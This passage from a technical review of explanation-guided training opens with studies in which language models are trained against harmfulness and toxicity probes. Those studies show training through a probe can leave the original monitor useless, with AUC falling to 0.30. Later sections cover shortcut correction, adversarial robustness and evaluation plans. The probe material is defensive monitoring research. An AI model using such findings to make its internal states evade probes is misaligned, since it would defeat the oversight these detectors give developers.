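| Gradients through an updated probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 98, 90 | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80, 86 | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen copy gave the least harmful model and kept the original probe working, but the model refused more safe requests. Longer training made its behaviour worse, and its answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored as harmless. Longer training through a probe damaged the original probe instead. After 400 updates, that probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below harmless ones, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

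### Using a probe to choose preferred responses

A probe can also influence training by choosing the examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. For each comment, either an ordinary text classifier or one or more probes selected the least toxic reply as the preferred response for DPO and the most toxic as the rejected one. No gradients passed through the probes.

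Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the results afterwards, including the AUC of probes kept out of training and of new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Judge | Toxic replies (%) | Held-out probes (AUC) | New probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Detection was worst when training used no probe. This fits Fel and colleagues' argument that ordinary training can also make a model harder to monitor. But when Wehner and Fritz ran preference training with a text-based judge of harmfulness, the original probe's performance hardly changed. They describe their results as noisy, and each comes from a single run. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

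They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments while penalising the score of a frozen probe, with gradients passing through it. The penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The frozen probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and new probes reached 0.973.

### Keeping a reliable detector

The language models in these detection tests had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for and had labelled examples of it. Fel and colleagues ran each Countdown method three times but each harmfulness setting only once. They note that a model might hide a feature in ways they did not study, such as spreading it across layers or words.

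The choice of test text is another limitation. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on answers from an existing dataset and on Countdown attempts from the original model. Good results show that the trained model still represents the difference when it processes such text, but not that a probe would catch the rare cases in which the trained model itself misbehaves.

If a developer still wants to train on a detector, these results favour using its score as a reward without passing gradients through the detector. Scoring the responses with a frozen copy of the model gives further protection but needs extra computation. If gradients must pass through a probe, updating it works better than freezing it, although the original probe may then be useless for monitoring.

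The developer should also keep a separate detector that isn't used in training. Using it to adjust the reward or choose between training runs would indirectly optimise against it too. A probe on another layer may not be separate enough. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A separate model that reads the responses is also useful because changes to the trained model's activations don't affect it directly.

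If the developer keeps some labelled examples out of training, they can use them afterwards to fit new linear and nonlinear probes and compare these with the original probe. Someone also needs to read the model's answers, because an irrelevant answer, such as a chicken recipe, can receive a low harmfulness score just as a clear refusal can.

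## Testing whether the model became more robust

A correction can change a model's heatmaps, probe results and detector scores without improving its predictions. Developers usually hope the correction will make the model more robust, but "more robust" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model is more accurate in new settings | Accuracy on data from hospitals, cameras or text sources that supplied nothing for training or tuning |
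| The model fails less often when the shortcut breaks | Worst-group accuracy on test data with every combination of label and shortcut |
| The model resists small deliberate changes | Accuracy after an attacker who knows the model's weights has searched for the most harmful small change |

A new hospital differs from the training hospitals in many ways at once, so better accuracy there doesn't show that the model stopped using a particular shortcut. Worst-group accuracy tests for that shortcut specifically, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles the other differences at a new hospital.

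The two-feature bird model shows that the second and third claims need not both be true. The weights (2, 2) and (4, 0) both give a margin of 4 in training, but only the second model still works when the background flips. An attacker who may change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, which is $4\epsilon$ for both models. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change instead, the attacker needs a change of about 1.4 to reach the first model's decision boundary and only 1.0 to reach the second's, so removing the shortcut makes the model easier to attack under this limit.

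### Small deliberate changes

A simple attack on an image classifier moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\ell).$$

The attack follows the input gradient, so penalising that gradient is a natural defence. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) trained networks to minimise $\ell+\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$. This penalty covers every pixel, so it needs no mask and doesn't specify which features are desired.

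They tested the penalty on images of digits, house numbers and letters. Networks trained with it resisted attacks designed to fool other networks, and when the attacks used large step sizes, they usually did better than networks trained on attacked images. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. On house numbers, combining the penalty with training on attacked images gave the best protection.

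Later tests on larger networks were more favourable to the gradient penalty. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), training on attacked images gave about 5% better robustness than a gradient penalty but took more than twice as long. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar gap for a Swin Transformer, a more recent kind of image classifier. Under a standard set of strong attacks on ImageNet, accuracy was 51.6% with the gradient penalty and 56.1% with the best training on attacked images. The gradient penalty used 60% of the computation of a common version of training on attacked images.

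Shao and colleagues also applied their influence penalty to every input. The resulting network's accuracy fell only slightly under attack, while the accuracy of a network trained with the original input-gradient penalty fell steeply. However, they built the attacks from influence functions, the quantity that their method had trained the network to suppress, so the attacks may be too weak to reveal the network's real vulnerabilities.

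In all these experiments, the protection came from making the network less sensitive to changes anywhere in the image. If a penalty covers only a marked region, an attacker can still alter the rest of the image, so a developer who has removed a shortcut this way has no reason to expect the network to resist attacks.

### Random cues in question answering

The same general smoothing could explain gains that researchers credit to explanations. In visual question answering, a model is asked a question about an image, but models often answer from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can answer "tennis" without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 reveals this because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

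The methods HINT and SCR train a model to respond more strongly to image regions that people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Regions the model learned to use | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
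|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions, from human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, the same throughout | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn on each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant, and the versions got about 90% of the same questions right or wrong. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and test, test accuracy fell from 64% to between 59% and 62%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training.

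They then tried to get the same effect without any cues, by adding a second loss that always asks for a score of zero. For a correct answer with predicted probability $p$, the two losses sum to

$$-\log p-\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.5$, so the model can never become confident. Applying this to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

With the human cues, the region that most influenced a correct answer was more often a relevant one than with the other cues. But it was relevant for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR, and the human cues brought no extra accuracy. In an Alignment Forum review of such papers, Quintin guesses that random cues help by shrinking the model's input gradients, which makes its behaviour smoother.

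*VisFIS* (2022) provides the best evidence that the content of human explanations can matter. It trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, be uncertain without them, ignore changes elsewhere, and have explanations that match the human ones. On a set of computer-generated scenes, this raised accuracy by 4.7 points on questions unlike those in training and by 1.1 points on similar ones, compared with the best method that used no human explanations, which trained the model to answer from random parts of the image. The gains disappeared when random explanations replaced the human ones.

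Most of the older methods in the same comparison did no better than training without human cues. On another dataset, *VisFIS* gained only about one point on unfamiliar questions. *VisFIS* also found that, among models with equal accuracy on familiar questions, measures of whether a model was "right for the right reason" did not predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones, which complicates the use of explanations as a test of robustness.

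### Better heatmaps and better predictions in chest X-rays

Gao and colleagues note that most studies measure explanation quality and prediction quality separately. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured both on the same networks, with ten training runs per method.

One task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken either from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from one side, while in the test set 90% had been X-rayed from the other. Medical experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease, and the methods used these boxes to discourage the model from relying on the rest of the image. The table gives the AUC and the overlap between heatmaps and boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which view and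 disease were unrelated.

| Training method | AUC, view reversed | Overlap, view reversed | AUC, view unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Training only on images with the outside scrambled | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial branch that detects scrambling | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
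| Activation difference | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The activation-difference method penalises the distance between the representations of an X-ray and of a copy with the pixels outside the box scrambled. It gave the best predictions but the worst heatmaps. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals, the same method raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58 but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Training on scrambled images reached an AUC of 0.77 with an overlap of 0.38.

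An AUC of 0.20 means the network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because it followed the view. A network that ignored the image would score 0.50, so most of the improvement could come from weakening the shortcut, without the network learning more about pneumonia. Only scores well above 0.50 show that the network used real evidence. Several methods also made the network considerably worse when view and disease were unrelated.

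Heatmaps and accuracy improved together on artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner. In the X-rays, the shortcut was the view, which changes the whole picture, including the lungs inside the expert's box, so no mask can separate it from the disease. These results are therefore strong evidence against judging a correction by its heatmaps, but weaker evidence against using masks for shortcuts confined to one part of the image. Viviano and colleagues also chose settings on validation data in which the correlation was already reversed. A developer without such data might see smaller gains.

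### Explanation penalties on text models

Text models can be trained in a similar way. People mark the words that justify a label, and training penalises the model when its attributions differ from the marks. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined whether this helps on unfamiliar text. They trained a language model to judge the sentiment of short film reviews, then tested it on reviews of products and restaurants and on long film reviews. With gradient-times-input attributions and an absolute-error penalty, accuracy on short film reviews stayed at 94%. It rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on products, from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurants and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews.

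Another test used contrast sets, in which people make small edits that change a text's meaning and therefore its label. The model got both the original and every edited version right in 81% of cases, up from 74%. A general list of sentiment words often worked about as well as words marked by hand.

On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same method raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46% to 52%. But the share of contrast cases that the model got entirely right barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.5%.

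These averages come from three training runs, and results for ordinary training on the long film reviews varied by almost seven points between runs. The main comparison also does not include a model trained on randomly marked words, a control that changed the conclusion in question answering.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the sentiment experiment with 15 runs and the same kind of language model. On the long film reviews, training with gradient-times-input attributions improved the score by 0.1 points, compared with 5.7 in Joshi and colleagues' test. Training with attention, which measures how strongly the last layer weights each word, improved it by 2.1 points, compared with 6.3. The two tests used slightly different measures (F1 score and accuracy), but that can hardly explain the gap. Part of the remaining benefit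 came from having fewer bad runs.

Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether the model relied more on the marked words, using an AUC for how well attributions pick out those words. Training on attention raised the AUC from 0.36 to 0.79 when measured with the same attention scores. With five other attribution methods, it rose by at most 0.06, and with four of them it changed by less than 0.01. Training had improved the attention-based explanation but left the rest of the model's computation nearly the same.

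Requiring a very low explanation loss on attributions that combine all layers forced a wider change. All the attribution methods then agreed more closely with the words that people had marked, but the F1 score fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on the original reviews and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other collections. The earlier improvement in predictions therefore did not come from relying more on those words.

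In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained with human reasons on data containing strong shortcuts did better on clean test sets than models trained with a gradient penalty or without explanations. This held on three datasets of different sizes.

### Methods that use no explanation

A correction should also beat methods without one, starting with well-tuned ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark in which each algorithm trains on several sources of images and is tested on another. No algorithm beat ordinary training by a significant margin under equal conditions. Ordinary training even outperformed all previously published results when its settings were chosen on held-out data from the training sources. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training further and also outperformed more recent methods. Many reported gains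 may therefore come from comparing new methods with a poorly tuned baseline.

DomainBed tests new settings. For a known shortcut, group-robust training is a closer competitor. It divides the training data into groups $g$ by label and shortcut, and minimises the loss of the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right].$$

In practice, the algorithm updates on all groups and gives more weight to those with high losses. It also needs strong weight decay or early stopping, because a large network can memorise a small group without learning to recognise it.

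*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* describes a method that takes less compute. It assumes that an ordinary network has already learned the desired features but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. The developer retrains only that layer on a small set with equally many examples from every group, preferably examples the network hasn't seen. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to match group-robust training.

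*ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that both methods rely on group labels. They also need counterexamples. If every bird matches its background, only two groups exist, and the bird models with weights (2, 2) and (4, 0) have the same loss on both groups. Adding a waterbird on land creates a third group, where the first model's loss is 0.69 and the second's is 0.018, so group-robust training favours the second model.

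Without counterexamples, only an explanation or other outside knowledge can indicate which feature the model should use. A mask or a concept direction can provide this information, as in the Waterbirds penalties, which used 64 pairs of images and no labelled counterexamples. If a developer can collect labelled counterexamples, simpler methods that use them directly become an alternative to explanations.

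### A comparison from 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared both kinds of method when counterexamples were scarce. They used nine versions of five image datasets, including lymph node patches where the hospital was the shortcut. In eight versions, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth was a small medical dataset of ovarian follicles, where follicle size is a misleading clue to growth stage.

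Two of the methods come from class artifact compensation. One is the projection that removes a concept direction, and the other is Dreyer and colleagues' penalty on the output's gradient along that direction. A third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an image generator to edit each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This provides the missing counterexamples to the shortcut, and earlier work found that it can help even when the shortcut holds in every training image.

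The table shows results averaged over the nine versions. Methods that need group labels received correct ones. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and shortcut.

| Method | Average group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group-robust training | 71.3 | 48.4 |
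| Projection | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| Concept penalty | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The explanation-based methods lead in average group accuracy, but the ranking depends on the data. In one version of the lymph node task, last-layer retraining came first with 81.8%. The concept penalty and counterfactual distillation did not improve on the uncorrected model's 75.4%, and distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

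The comparison also favours the winning method because it had information that the other methods lacked. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data for the same task. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced the method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, usually only 32, and in most cases the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn. Delzer and Bender corrected only one starting network per dataset version. All the networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch, so the ranking may not apply to large pretrained models.

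The groups were also hard to find. Delzer and Bender tried to replace the correct group labels with ones from spectral relevance analysis, which clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. The concept penalty had raised average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with these labels.

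Two validation images per rare group were also too few for choosing settings. A network that classifies 30% of a rare group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is $1-0.91^{20}$, or 85%. The developer could then select a network that fails on most of the group.

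### A test plan

A developer can combine the lessons of these studies into one evaluation:

1. Test the attribution method before training on it. Quintin suggests penalising every feature that is useful for a task. If accuracy stays high while the attributions fall to zero, the network is using information that the method doesn't detect.
2. Tune ordinary training as thoroughly as the corrected model, with the same data and number of trials. If counterexamples exist, include group-robust training and last-layer retraining.
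3. Train a control with a meaningless explanation: masks of the same size in random places, shuffled feature values for an extra branch, or a random concept direction. Match the strength of the penalty as well. Only the gain over this control can count as evidence for the content of the explanation. In the cancer study, a branch that predicted noise produced half of the external gain.
4. Swap the undesired feature while keeping the rest of the input the same, and count how many predictions change. Editing can itself disturb a model, so replace some water backgrounds with other water backgrounds for comparison. Swap a desired feature too, because a model that ignores everything would pass the first test.
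5. Keep a shifted test set that plays no part in training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop. If tuning requires shifted data, take it from a different hospital or source.
6. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds, and more if the results vary widely. Report the spread and the worst run along with the average.
7. Search the corrected model for new shortcuts by repeating the original diagnosis and comparing errors across other recorded properties, such as scanner or age. In Delzer and Bender's lymph node data, a black bar happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. A network that can no longer use the stain could turn to the bar.

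If the developer also claims resistance to deliberate changes, the plan needs attacks that use the final model's own weights, including some that don't depend on gradients.

### How many patients a small gain needs

Suppose a hospital tests two networks on 20 patients with cancer and 20 without, and the AUC is 0.85 for the old network and 0.88 for the new one. There are $20\times20=400$ pairs of a patient with cancer and one without, so the new network ranks 12 more pairs correctly. Each patient with cancer appears in 20 pairs, so a single patient could account for the whole gain if the new network scored that patient above 12 more patients without cancer and changed nothing else.

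A standard approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.062. Because both networks scored the same patients, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.062\times\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}\approx0.039.$$

The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −0.05 to +0.11, which includes a substantial loss. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so the hospital would need about 140 patients in each group for a gain of 0.03 to be twice its standard error. It would need about 270 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

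As in the cancer study, more patches per patient or more training runs would not make up for having so few patients. The hospital can estimate the uncertainty in the AUC difference from its own data by repeatedly drawing 40 patients with replacement, keeping each patient's patches together, and recomputing the difference.
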